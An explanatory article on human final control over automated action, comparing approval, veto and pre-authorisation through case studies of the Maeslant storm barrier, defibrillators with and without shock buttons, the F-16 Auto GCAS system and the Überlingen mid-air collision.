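# Human final control over machine action: must a person press the button?

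## What it means for a person to have the last decision

Human final control is the requirement that a person make the last decision before a machine acts, the one that settles whether the action happens. Lawmakers apply the requirement to automated decisions about people, armed forces apply it to weapons, and software companies apply it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The usual phrase for it is "a human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to separate fields that gave the human different jobs. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises the action, and in machine learning the human's responses help to train the model. So the phrase now covers arrangements that give the person very different powers.

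### One barrier, three arrangements

The Maeslant Barrier closes the waterway between the port of Rotterdam and the North Sea when a storm threatens to flood the land behind it. Its two doors, each 210 metres wide, fill with water and sink to the bottom within two hours, according to *Maeslant Barrier* by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency. Suppose a computer forecasts the water level and an officer is on duty. Under approval, the computer reports that the water will rise too high, and the doors stay open until the officer says yes. Under a veto, the computer announces that it will close the doors in twenty minutes, and it does so unless the officer says no. Under pre-authorisation, officials choose a water level months earlier, and the computer closes the doors whenever a forecast reaches it.

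If the officer is alert and agrees with the computer, the doors close under all three arrangements. If she falls asleep, the doors still close under a veto or pre-authorisation, but under approval they stay open and the sea comes in. So the arrangements differ chiefly in the default, meaning what the system does if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its account of human involvement on this point. It compares a person who must approve to a gate, because the process cannot proceed without that person, and a person with a veto to a switch, because the process runs anyway and the person can only redirect it. An officer with a veto who watches closely and lets the doors close has made no causal difference to that closure, although she would have stopped a bad one.

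Under both a veto and pre-authorisation, the machine acts if the person does nothing, at least inside the limits. They differ in what the person can still affect. The officer with a veto can stop tonight's closure, whereas the officials who set the level decided about a whole class of storms, and the computer does nothing in any storm outside that class. Ordinary engineering also fixes in advance what a machine will do, so Baum and Laux distinguish pre-authorisation from it by requiring that the people who set the limits be able to watch the results and revise the limits while the machine is in service.

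The real barrier runs on pre-authorisation. Dutch Water Sector, a trade news site, describes a computer that predicts the sea level from the wind and the tide and starts the closing procedure when it expects a surge of 3 metres. For storm Eleanor, in January 2018, Rijkswaterstaat lowered that level to 2.6 metres. People decided on the threshold in advance, and the computer applied it. In storm Pia, on 21 December 2023, the barrier again closed without anyone's approval, the Netherlands Water Partnership reported.

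The responsible ministry chose this arrangement for safety reasons. CGI, the company that built the decision system, writes that manual control would have made the barrier less reliable, because a person fails once in every 1,000 decisions. That number deserves little weight, since CGI has a product to sell and no single rate can hold for every kind of human decision. The ministry's reasoning holds without the number, provided that the computer is more dependable than a person at this one task and that a missed closure does more damage than a needless one, which delays ships for some hours.

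With a weapon, the harm usually comes from acting, which is an argument for holding fire unless a person approves the attack. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, objects to giving a person only a veto, because the attack then goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), thinks this undermines presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians.

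One machine can also combine all three arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change (approval) and picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it (veto). It also brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene, at a sensitivity the driver may have adjusted beforehand (pre-authorisation). Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which of the car's actions is meant.

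### The loop labels and the ten-level scale

In common use, a person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop watches and can stop it, and a person out of the loop does neither. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the idea back at least to 1965, when a review for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, applied all three labels to weapons. It defined a robot as having a human in the loop if it can deliver force only on a human command, on the loop if an operator can override it, and out of the loop if it needs no human input.

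DiNapoli, a lawyer in the United States Army, wants the Department of Defense to drop labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop." His best argument is that which label applies depends on which process one is describing. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving, since the driver steers and decides when to turn the system on, but only on the loop if the process is keeping the distance. DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no standard for how much the person must contribute, so somebody who glances at a screen counts the same as somebody who studies it.

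These labels are least consistent for pre-authorisation, where three sources use different labels for roughly the same arrangement. Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as one way of being "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews overall results. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO whom DiNapoli cites, regards a human who gives only the initial order as "out of the loop". Approval, veto and pre-authorisation are safer terms because each implies a default.

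In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on steering undersea vehicles from a distance, Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and they never intended the scale as guidance for designers. The table follows the scale's 2000 wording, as reproduced in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019). It quotes levels 5 and 6 and shortens the others, and an added last column shows who decides whether the action happens.

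| Level | What the computer does | Who has the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The person |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | The person, by approval |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The person, if quick enough; otherwise the machine |
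| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The machine |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The machine |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The machine |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The machine |

Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between level 5 and level 6, although the step looks like any other on the scale. This is because a machine at level 5 acts only if the person approves, while one at level 6 acts unless the person objects. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mostly in what the computer tells the person, and none of them depends on who set the limits within which the machine acts. The Maeslant Barrier would therefore be rated level 7 or higher, and so would a barrier whose computer had chosen the 3-metre limit itself.

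Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes the scale for having one dimension. The scale places human control at one end and automation at the other, so more of one must mean less of the other. He would measure them separately and aim for high levels of both. The barrier supports his view, since it is highly automated and yet officials changed what it would do in storm Eleanor by changing one number. His point holds for control in general, but there is less room for both in the last decision about a particular action, because the action either waits for a person or does not.

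Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A person can choose the action alone and still depend on a machine for all the information she bases that choice on.

### Goals, off switches and answerability

A person can choose a machine's goal without deciding on each act that serves it. The United States Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly beside crewed ones, and its then secretary, Frank Kendall, said in 2022 that the crewed aircraft would be "calling plays". DiNapoli observes that in American football, few people would count a coach as taking part in a play because he called it. Similarly, in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) write that the principal who supplies an AI agent's objective need not be the operator who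 approves steps or takes over, and the people whom the agent affects may be neither. However, a goal gets closer to pre-authorisation as it becomes more specific. An order to protect the convoy leaves almost everything to the machine, whereas an order to fire only on incoming missiles, in this area, for the next hour, decides much of it in advance.

Being able to switch a machine off later is also different from having the last decision, since it may come too late for the action at hand. As Baum and Laux point out, a person who reads a system's log can change its later behavior, but not the decisions already made. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A person can also have the last decision without being able to reverse it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, remark that nobody can recall a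 thrown stone, or many missiles after launch. They use this example to argue against ICRAC's demand that every attack come with a means of rapid suspension, which few weapons in history would have met.

A person can be accountable for an action without having had the last decision about it. A commander, for example, can be accountable for an attack without pulling the trigger. A pilot who bombs a planned target has the last decision in the sense that the bomb stays on the aircraft until the pilot releases it. But lawyers, staff officers and commanders may have chosen the target, and Horowitz and Scharre hold each of them responsible for their own part.

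### Four conditions for a real decision

To have the last decision in fact and not only on paper, a person needs information that does not come only from the machine, time to use it, and freedom to refuse, and the refusal must take effect. Writers in several fields give similar lists. Sharkey requires that an operator know the situation in the target area and have time to deliberate and the means to abort. The University of York, in its guidance on autonomous systems, says that people can override a machine only if they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so.

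The condition on information is the most disputed. Mitchell and colleagues think that a human in the loop helps only if that human has an independent view into it. Horowitz and Scharre had already considered a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. They regard the pilot as in control, even though sensors and computers supply everything the pilot sees, because the pilot combines the readings with what he or she already knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation. The pilot therefore has information from outside the machine, even without seeing the target directly.

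For harder cases, Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means. A judge who receives a computed risk score can also weigh the case file and the law, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a computer's overlay cannot check the overlay by eye. Their most troubling example is an intensive care doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that the doctor has adopted its criteria for which patients are in danger. This doctor may override the system often and still have no independent view.

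How much time a person needs depends on what they have to do in it. A pilot in a dogfight may decide well in seconds. Mitchell and colleagues observe that AI agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, so an agent's user may have all afternoon and still fail.

A person can lose the freedom to refuse even when nobody explicitly forbids it. An official may have to clear two hundred files a day and write a justification whenever she disagrees with the computer, but never when she agrees, so that each refusal takes her an extra twenty minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists a remedy, which is to require a documented reason for agreement too. A refusal must also take effect, and a driver's objection to an automatic emergency brake has no effect if the car has already stopped.

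Suppose a guard in a windowless room has orders to press a button that fires a weapon whenever a light turns green. Horowitz and Scharre use nearly the same case to show what "meaningful human control" excludes. The phrase refers to the demand that human control over a system be real enough to carry moral and legal responsibility. Formally, the guard approves each shot and is in the loop, at level 5 of the scale. A refusal would take effect, because the weapon cannot fire unless the guard presses the button. The guard may even have time to decide, if the light stays on for an hour. But the guard knows only that the light is green and has orders that leave no freedom to refuse, so the last decision belongs to whatever turns the light green.

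To have the last decision, a person needs both information about the target and the freedom to refuse. Someone who can see the target but is under orders to press the button does not have the decision. *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) describes a person who is free to refuse but lacks information, sitting in a box with a screen that shows suggestions and two buttons marked yes and no. This person may press no, but will press yes because nothing suggests that the machine is wrong.

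The guard and the person in the box both give nominal approval, commonly called rubber-stamping, which is approval by a person who lacks the information, time or freedom to refuse. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux in holding that a gate provides no oversight if people pass it as a matter of routine. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes developers for offering a human in the loop as reassurance without showing that the human can do the job, and quotes the scholar Ben Green, who calls people's ability to oversee algorithms "an uninterrogated assumption".

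Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine says, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. It differs from nominal approval, which is a defect of the arrangement that an employer can fix with better information, more time or a real right to refuse. Automation bias can spoil a decision even when all four conditions are met. Sharkey attributes it to the fast, automatic reasoning people use for routine work, in which they tend to accept a suggestion and do not look for missing evidence. Mitchell and colleagues add that people agree with a system more readily when they see its answer before forming their own.

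For weapons, Sharkey rejects both human approval and the human veto. He accepts only arrangements in which a human first deliberates about the target or, with enough time and attention, chooses from a list. Baum and Laux, however, infer that an overseer with a veto who is prepared and able to intervene may protect people better than a clerk who clicks "approve" on everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and predicts that it will decay into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. The formally strictest arrangement is therefore not necessarily the safest in practice, and the number of decisions each person handles per day may matter more than whether the arrangement is called approval or a veto.

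### Reasons and costs

There are different kinds of reasons for requiring a person to make the final decision. A person may catch a machine's error before it does harm. A person who decides can also answer for the result, which guards against a responsibility gap, where harm is done through a machine and nobody can fairly be held responsible. People whose lives or rights are at stake may be owed another human being's attention out of respect. Finally, a person who has to stop and decide can slow an escalation that machines on both sides would otherwise speed up.

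The most obvious drawback of giving a person the last decision is delay. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy had this in mind when he told American senators in 2020, in testimony that DiNapoli quotes, that commanders needed humans on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance". People also make errors that a machine would not, which is why the Dutch ministry left the barrier to a computer. Their attention fades when a system rarely fails, as the Future of Life Institute reported from research on self-driving cars. It also fades when an agent keeps asking for permission, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Finally, blame can fall on the wrong person. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre suggests that the real victims of killer robots may be soldiers who have to take responsibility for actions that were not their own.

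## Defibrillators with and without a shock button

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable device that reads the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and gives an electric shock if that could correct the rhythm. Airports, stations and sports centres keep AEDs for anyone to use, trained or not. A semi-automatic AED prepares the shock and waits for the rescuer to press a button, so it works by approval. A fully automatic AED plays a warning and then gives the shock by itself. The rescuer has something close to a veto, because there are a few seconds in which to switch the device off.

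Most automated external defibrillators (AEDs) have a shock button. In *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers*, Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008) describe the worry that without the button, the rescuer no longer controls the timing, so the device might shock somebody who is touching the patient. Some manufacturers sell the same model with and without the button, which makes the AED an unusually good case for finding out what a final button adds.

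### What the rescuer can judge

The rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's bare chest. The pads pick up the heart's electrical activity, and software sorts it into rhythms that need a shock and rhythms that do not. The main rhythm that needs a shock is ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers of the heart quiver and pump no blood. A flat line and a normal beat do not need one. The software sorts rhythms partly by measuring the height of the waves, and it treats waves below a threshold that the manufacturer has chosen, usually between 0.1 and 0.2 millivolts, as a flat line.

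*Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005) gives the timing for the semi-automatic and automatic versions of one model. The analysis takes 10 seconds in both. The semi-automatic version is ready to shock 18 seconds after the analysis begins, and then sounds an alarm until somebody presses the button. The automatic version shocks after 21 seconds.

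St John, an ambulance charity in New Zealand, tells the public that the device makes the decision to shock, with or without a shock button, and that the button gives people time to stand back. The rescuer makes one medical judgement earlier, when she finds that the patient is unresponsive and not breathing normally and attaches the pads. The Heart-Aid, an early automatic device from 1979, automated part of that check as well. It had a breath sensor and could not give a shock while air was moving in and out of the patient.

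Once the pads are on, a layperson cannot check the software's reading of the heart rhythm. The voice prompt on the semi-automatic version is "Press flashing button", which puts her in nearly the same position as the guard who fires a weapon whenever a light turns green. Unlike the guard, she can see the patient and everyone nearby. Her approval of the shock is therefore nominal with respect to the heart rhythm, but it could be a real decision about whether everyone is clear of the patient.

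*Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a wrong shock that an untrained rescuer with a button would have had no reason to withhold. The patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers. The AED had an unusually low threshold of 0.08 millivolts, and the patient's waves were just high enough to pass it. At the second rhythm check, two minutes after the first, the software mistook them for ventricular fibrillation and a shock followed.

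### Whether the button keeps people clear

Hosmans and colleagues tested whether rescuers use the shock button for the one thing they can judge, which is whether anyone is touching the patient. They randomised 176 untrained laypeople to an automatic or a push-button version of the same AED, and had them treat a manikin while a bystander touched its upper arm. They used video to check who was touching the manikin when the shock was delivered. They discarded 26 runs because of technical problems or breaches of the protocol, which left 68 with the automatic version and 82 with the button.

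Neither the rescuer nor the bystander was touching the patient in 34% of the automatic runs, against 18% of the runs with the button (p=0.03, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a hundred). Rescuers kept their own hands off about equally often with either version, in 65% of all runs, but the bystander was clear in 37% of the automatic runs and 23% of the runs with the button. Of the 82 people who had a button, 67 pressed it while they or the bystander were touching the patient, which the button is supposed to prevent.

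The result for the bystander alone could be due to chance (p=0.07), and the discarded runs may have biased the comparison. Two thirds of the automatic runs were also unsafe. So the trial is rather weak evidence that removing the button makes people safer, but good evidence that the button does little to protect a bystander.

Hosmans and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference: the automatic version gives additional instructions, and rescuers with a button interact less with the bystander. The prompts that Beckers and colleagues list for a training version of this model fit the first reason. Both versions play "Everyone clear". The automatic one then plays a further warning not to touch the patient, at the point where the other tells the rescuer to press the button. If the extra warning explains the result, a manufacturer could add it to the semi-automatic version. If the second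 reason is right, the button does some harm, because it draws the rescuer's eyes to the device when she should be looking at the bystander. The trial changed both things at once, so its results cannot separate their effects.

Beckers and colleagues found that people delivered a shock faster with the button than without it. They tested 236 first-year medical students in Aachen, each alone with a manikin and a training device that gave no current. Half of the students had a device with a shock button. Without any instruction, the students took an average of 77.5 seconds to deliver a shock with the button and 85.2 seconds without it. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture, the times were 55 and 59.6 seconds. The automatic version has an extra three-second delay built in, which accounts for most of the later gap but less than half of the earlier one. Beckers and colleagues suspect that the software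 caused the difference, and think that timing the voice prompts differently might change the result.

After the lecture, three students with the automatic version failed to give any shock. The voice prompts confused them, and they turned the device off while trying to press a shock button that was not there. All 118 students with the semi-automatic version delivered a shock, but five were touching the manikin when they did so, compared with none of the 115 who delivered a shock with the automatic version.

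Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) rate the risk to rescuers from an accidental shock as low, whereas a patient in ventricular fibrillation who never gets a shock will usually die. By that standard, the three failures to deliver a shock are worse than the five touches. But the numbers are tiny, and the difference was reversed before the lecture, when six students failed to deliver a shock with the button and four without it. The lecture covered AEDs in general and may have taught some students to expect a button.

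A smaller Korean study, *Comparing the fully-automated external defibrillator and semi-automated external defibrillator used by laypersons* (Koh and Kim, 2013), found the opposite on speed. Its 33 lay participants tried both kinds on a manikin. They took 54.5 seconds with the automatic device and 64.8 with the semi-automatic one, and 23 of them preferred the automatic device. However, all 33 used the semi-automatic device first, so they had some practice before using the automatic one. The students in Aachen became more than twenty seconds faster between their first and second attempts, although they had a lecture in between, so practice could plausibly explain the ten-second difference in the Korean study.

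Whether a defibrillator has a shock button may hardly matter for someone who has had a little instruction and is alone with the patient. In a follow-up by the Aachen group, *Retention of skills in medical students following minimal theoretical instructions* (2007), 59 students used one kind or the other, and all of them stayed clear of the manikin. Six months after a single short lesson, they took about 60 seconds to deliver a shock, only three seconds longer than right after the lesson.

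### Real cardiac arrests

The most dramatic figures in favour of automatic devices come from *In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators*, an older study of ambulance crews in neighbouring communities, some using automatic devices and others semi-automatic ones. With automatic devices, the shock came 16.6 seconds after the crew placed the leads, compared with 44.3 seconds with semi-automatic ones. Of the patients treated with automatic devices, 26% survived to leave hospital, compared with none of those treated with semi-automatic devices (p=0.04).

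The study does not show that the missing button caused that whole difference. Nobody randomised the patients, and although the two programmes appeared to have similar response times and patients, one community may have had better hospitals or more practised crews. The devices also differed in more than the button, since the semi-automatic ones were better at detecting ventricular fibrillation. The study must have been small, because a gap of 26 percentage points would give a far lower p-value than 0.04 with hundreds of patients. The delay is also too short to explain the survival gap. Even if every lost minute reduced survival by ten percentage points, 28 seconds would account for about five of the 26. The faster shock is believable, but the difference in survival could easily be due to chance differences between the patients in the two communities.

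Recordings from AEDs in real use give a better idea of what goes wrong at the button. In *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017) examined 1,114 recordings from 2012 to 2014. The software advised a shock 1,091 times, and in 59 of those cases no shock followed. The operator failed to deliver the shock in 33 cases and pressed the "off" button in eight, and somebody had removed the AED in 17.

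The software's advice to shock was wrong 44 times, or 4% of the total, and only two of the resulting shocks changed the patient's rhythm. A rescuer could in principle have refused each time, but the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the person refuses, can hardly be better than luck when the person cannot tell wrong proposals from right ones. If the 33 failures to deliver a shock were unrelated to whether the advice was correct, one or two of them prevented a needless shock and more than thirty left a patient without a needed one.

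Zijlstra and colleagues conclude that fully automatic AEDs may prevent the majority of errors. That seems right for the 33 undelivered shocks but too hopeful for some of the other errors. An automatic device cannot help a patient once somebody has removed it. Operators also caused 28 of the 44 wrong recommendations. A common mistake with AEDs is to continue chest compressions while the software is reading the rhythm. If this made an automatic device misread the rhythm, it could shock a patient whom somebody might still be touching.

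An earlier review, *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use*, found 132 errors among 3,448 heart rhythms recorded outside hospital. In 130 of them a patient who needed a shock did not get one, and the other two were inappropriate shocks. The review attributed 70 of the errors to the operator and 55 to the device. Requiring a button press can at best prevent the rare inappropriate shock, and it makes missed shocks more likely because it adds a step that can go wrong.

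The shock button adds little safety here because the rescuer has so little to judge. Rescuers cannot assess the heart rhythm, and bystanders in the one trial that included them mostly failed to check what they could assess. The button would add more safety if a cardiologist were using it, since a cardiologist could read the trace and might well refuse a bad shock.

### Prompts, habits and newer software

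Other features of an AED can affect its use more than the button does. In *Effects of AED device features on performance by untrained laypersons*, a randomised trial of six models, 97% of users placed the pads adequately when the device gave detailed voice instructions, compared with 68% when it did not. *Automated external defibrillator use by untrained bystanders* compared four models with 64 volunteers. With two of the models, every pad went onto the manikin's skin, but with the worst, only half did, and some volunteers stuck the pads on top of the clothes. No volunteer had significant contact with the manikin during the shock, which suggests that the extra person holding the patient's arm contributed much to the low safety figures in the trial by Hosmans and colleagues.

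*The impact on users of an unfamiliar AED* (Slabe, Metelko and Dolenc Šparovec, 2024) found that 123 laypeople took an average of 34 seconds to deliver a shock with a model they did not know and 27 seconds with one they did, and that the unfamiliar models made them confused and anxious. The untrained students in Aachen lost about as much time when their device had no button. A town that installs both kinds should therefore expect some rescuers to look for a button that does not exist, and others to wait for a shock without pressing the button. Adding a prompt at the start to tell rescuers which kind they have would cost almost nothing.

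Resuscitation Council UK does not recommend either kind of defibrillator over the other. It describes both in its guidelines and tells rescuers using either kind to make sure that nobody is touching the patient.

The balance between the two designs could still shift as the software improves. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*, evaluated a program that reads the heart rhythm during chest compressions, so the rescuer need not stop for the analysis. This saves time, but her hands may be on the patient until just before the shock. An automatic device using such a program would need a very clear warning and a long enough pause for her to let go, and the case for letting her choose when to give the shock would be stronger.

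## Fighter aircraft that take control to avoid hitting the ground

Unlike a rescuer using an AED, the fighter pilot who most needs help may be unconscious. The United States Air Force has therefore fitted many of its fighters with software that takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot does not approve the manoeuvre. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin spent about thirty years developing this Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

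### Waiting until the last moment

Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe how the system works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital terrain map. The computer projects the flight path forward and compares it with the height of the ground nearby. It also models the recovery to work out the latest moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. At that moment the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright with its wings level, then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot gets control back as soon as the danger is over.

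On 5 May 2016 a student pilot was practising dogfighting over the American Southwest, with his instructor in a second F-16. He passed out when a turn of more than 8 g drained the blood from his brain. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that his jet fell from a height of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while the instructor called "recover" over the radio. The jet was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the autopilot rolled it upright and pulled up. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the student later told testers of the automatic recovery system that he usually got tunnel vision before a blackout, but had no warning that day.

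If the system had needed his approval to act, this student would have died, because the aircraft would have kept falling without it. An approval button in the instructor's cockpit might have saved him, but most pilots have nobody watching them that closely.

A disoriented pilot is awake and could press a button, but sees no reason to. In cloud, the inner ear gets used to a slow turn and stops registering it, so a pilot can feel level while the aircraft rolls over. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 pilot who, in June 2020, was looking at a display and let the aircraft bank to 135 degrees, most of the way to upside down. The nose dropped and the speed reached about 600 miles per hour. The software started the recovery at 13,520 feet above sea level, and the jet was about 2,600 feet above the ground when the recovery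 ended. Software that needed permission would have had to get it from a pilot who did not know that anything was wrong.

The Air Force had tried warnings first, but a study for the Defense Department in 2005 and 2006 found that fighters were still hitting the ground at the same rate despite numerous warning systems. Niedober and colleagues explain why better warnings would probably not have solved the problem. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The tests showed that pilots would accept an automatic recovery only if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, and found anything earlier a nuisance. But even a pilot who knows what is happening needs at least 2 seconds to react to a warning and begin a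 proper recovery. A useful warning therefore has to come at least half a second before pilots would want it. Asking the pilot to approve a recovery has the same problem, because the pilot needs time to take in the request and answer it.

Warnings sometimes work. In December 2016 an F-22 pilot over the Gulf of Mexico failed to notice that the nose was low. An alarm sounded at 1,540 feet, and the pilot pulled up without help after losing another 110 feet. At that rate of descent the water was almost ten seconds away, so the pilot had time to respond. The F-22 has a simpler version of the software, with a fixed minimum height that the pilot sets in advance, whereas the F-16's computer recalculates the limit as the terrain changes.

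### Why preventing collisions comes last

The Air Force gave the system three rules, in order of priority. The first is to do no harm: the system must not cause a loss of control or exceed the physical limits of the aircraft or the pilot. The second is not to interfere, so that pilots can still fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes after the first two rules, which a system that never acted would satisfy. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and Niedober and colleagues report that nuisance alarms had led pilots to turn off earlier warning systems. A needless 5 g pull-up could also be dangerous, for example with another aircraft flying just above.

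*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots about what made them trust the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false activations. The pilots also trusted it because it had worked reliably in tests and pulled up the way they had learned to. They liked the two arrowheads on the display in front of them, which move toward each other as a recovery approaches and let the pilot anticipate it. Airman Magazine writes that the system prompts the pilot before it takes over, which may refer to these arrowheads.

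Pilots had been adamant about keeping final authority over their aircraft. But when researchers asked for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with for this system, 65% of the test pilots chose level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts and then informs the person. Among 15 engineers who had worked on the system, 80% chose the same level.

These are small groups of people who knew the system unusually well. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who helped test it, co-wrote both studies. Niedober and colleagues expect that pilots who are new to the system may resist it. Neither study measured how often pilots in ordinary squadrons leave the system switched on, which would be better evidence of trust than an interview.

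Pilots may also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot who expects it to step in will fly more aggressively, and that the arrowheads could help such a pilot fly closer to the ground. Tucker Hamilton, who directed testing of the F-35 fighter, warned pilots not to use the system as a "crutch", according to AFRL. If pilots did take more risks, the system would prevent some crashes that it had made more likely, and a count of saved aircraft would not show this.

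### How much override to leave

Because pilots wanted final authority, the test team at first let them override the autopilot at any time. Skoog, quoted in a catalogue of aviation hazards kept by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, said the team changed its mind because even the slightest override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum height. In hard pull-ups, a 0.3-second override lost the aircraft hundreds of feet.

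That is a large loss for 0.3 seconds. An aircraft diving straight down at 600 miles per hour descends about 260 feet in that time, and in a shallower dive it loses less height. Part of the loss therefore probably came after the override ended, while the aircraft was returning to the pull-up.

As a compromise, the team designed the system to ignore the pilot's attempts to roll the aircraft or swing its nose sideways during a recovery, but to let the pilot pull up harder, as far as the aerodynamic limits allow. The pilot can also stop the recovery altogether with a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

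The student who blacked out in 2016 illustrates why this is sensible. He recalled being confused for one second after he woke, more than three times as long as the override that lost hundreds of feet. Then he saw the ground and pulled. The system allowed this input, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* notes that he added to the force of the recovery. Two more F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada in 2020, at 15,800 and 17,000 feet, and also woke during the pull-up and helped. According to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, the Air Force Safety Center judged that their own actions would have come too late.

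The paddle switch formally gives the pilot a veto, but nobody can judge a recovery carefully in a second or two, so the switch is mainly useful if the system malfunctions. The pilot makes the considered decision earlier, when choosing to fly with the system on.

### The number of pilots saved

On 2 December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). This is the latest count, but it comes from the manufacturer. The Air Force's own figure is slightly lower, at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. In July 2021 AFRL put the total at 11 pilots and 10 aircraft.

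The counts differ partly because people disagree about what a save is. For the F-22, the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves up to 2021, while Lockheed Martin counted only the one in Alaska. In one of the two disputed cases, over the Gulf of Mexico, the pilot pulled up after an alarm. In the other, over the Pacific in March 2021, the pilot dived towards the water at some 800 miles per hour while searching for an opponent in a practice dogfight, and the software took over at 4,520 feet. Cases in which the pilot was unconscious are much easier to judge, but whether this one was a save depends on what the pilot would have done in the next few seconds, which nobody can know.

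Even if a few of the 13 would have survived anyway, the record is good. The Air Force had predicted that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. Those tests show that it acts when it should, but they provide less evidence about how often it takes control unnecessarily over years of ordinary flying, and the published counts don't cover this either. Thuloweit mentions that in 2016 testers were working on fixes for problems found in service.

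Israel is buying the system for its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to install it in two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Überlingen: a person against the machine's advice

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board died. Both aircraft had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS only gave advice, and the pilots had to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

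An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two stations, noticed late that both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued a command to climb in the Tupolev and a command to descend in the Boeing. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and they collided a little over half a minute later.

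The Tupolev's crew were awake and had some time, but they had no way to tell which of two contradictory instructions was based on better information. The controller did not know what TCAS had told the two crews. The German investigators also found that the rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

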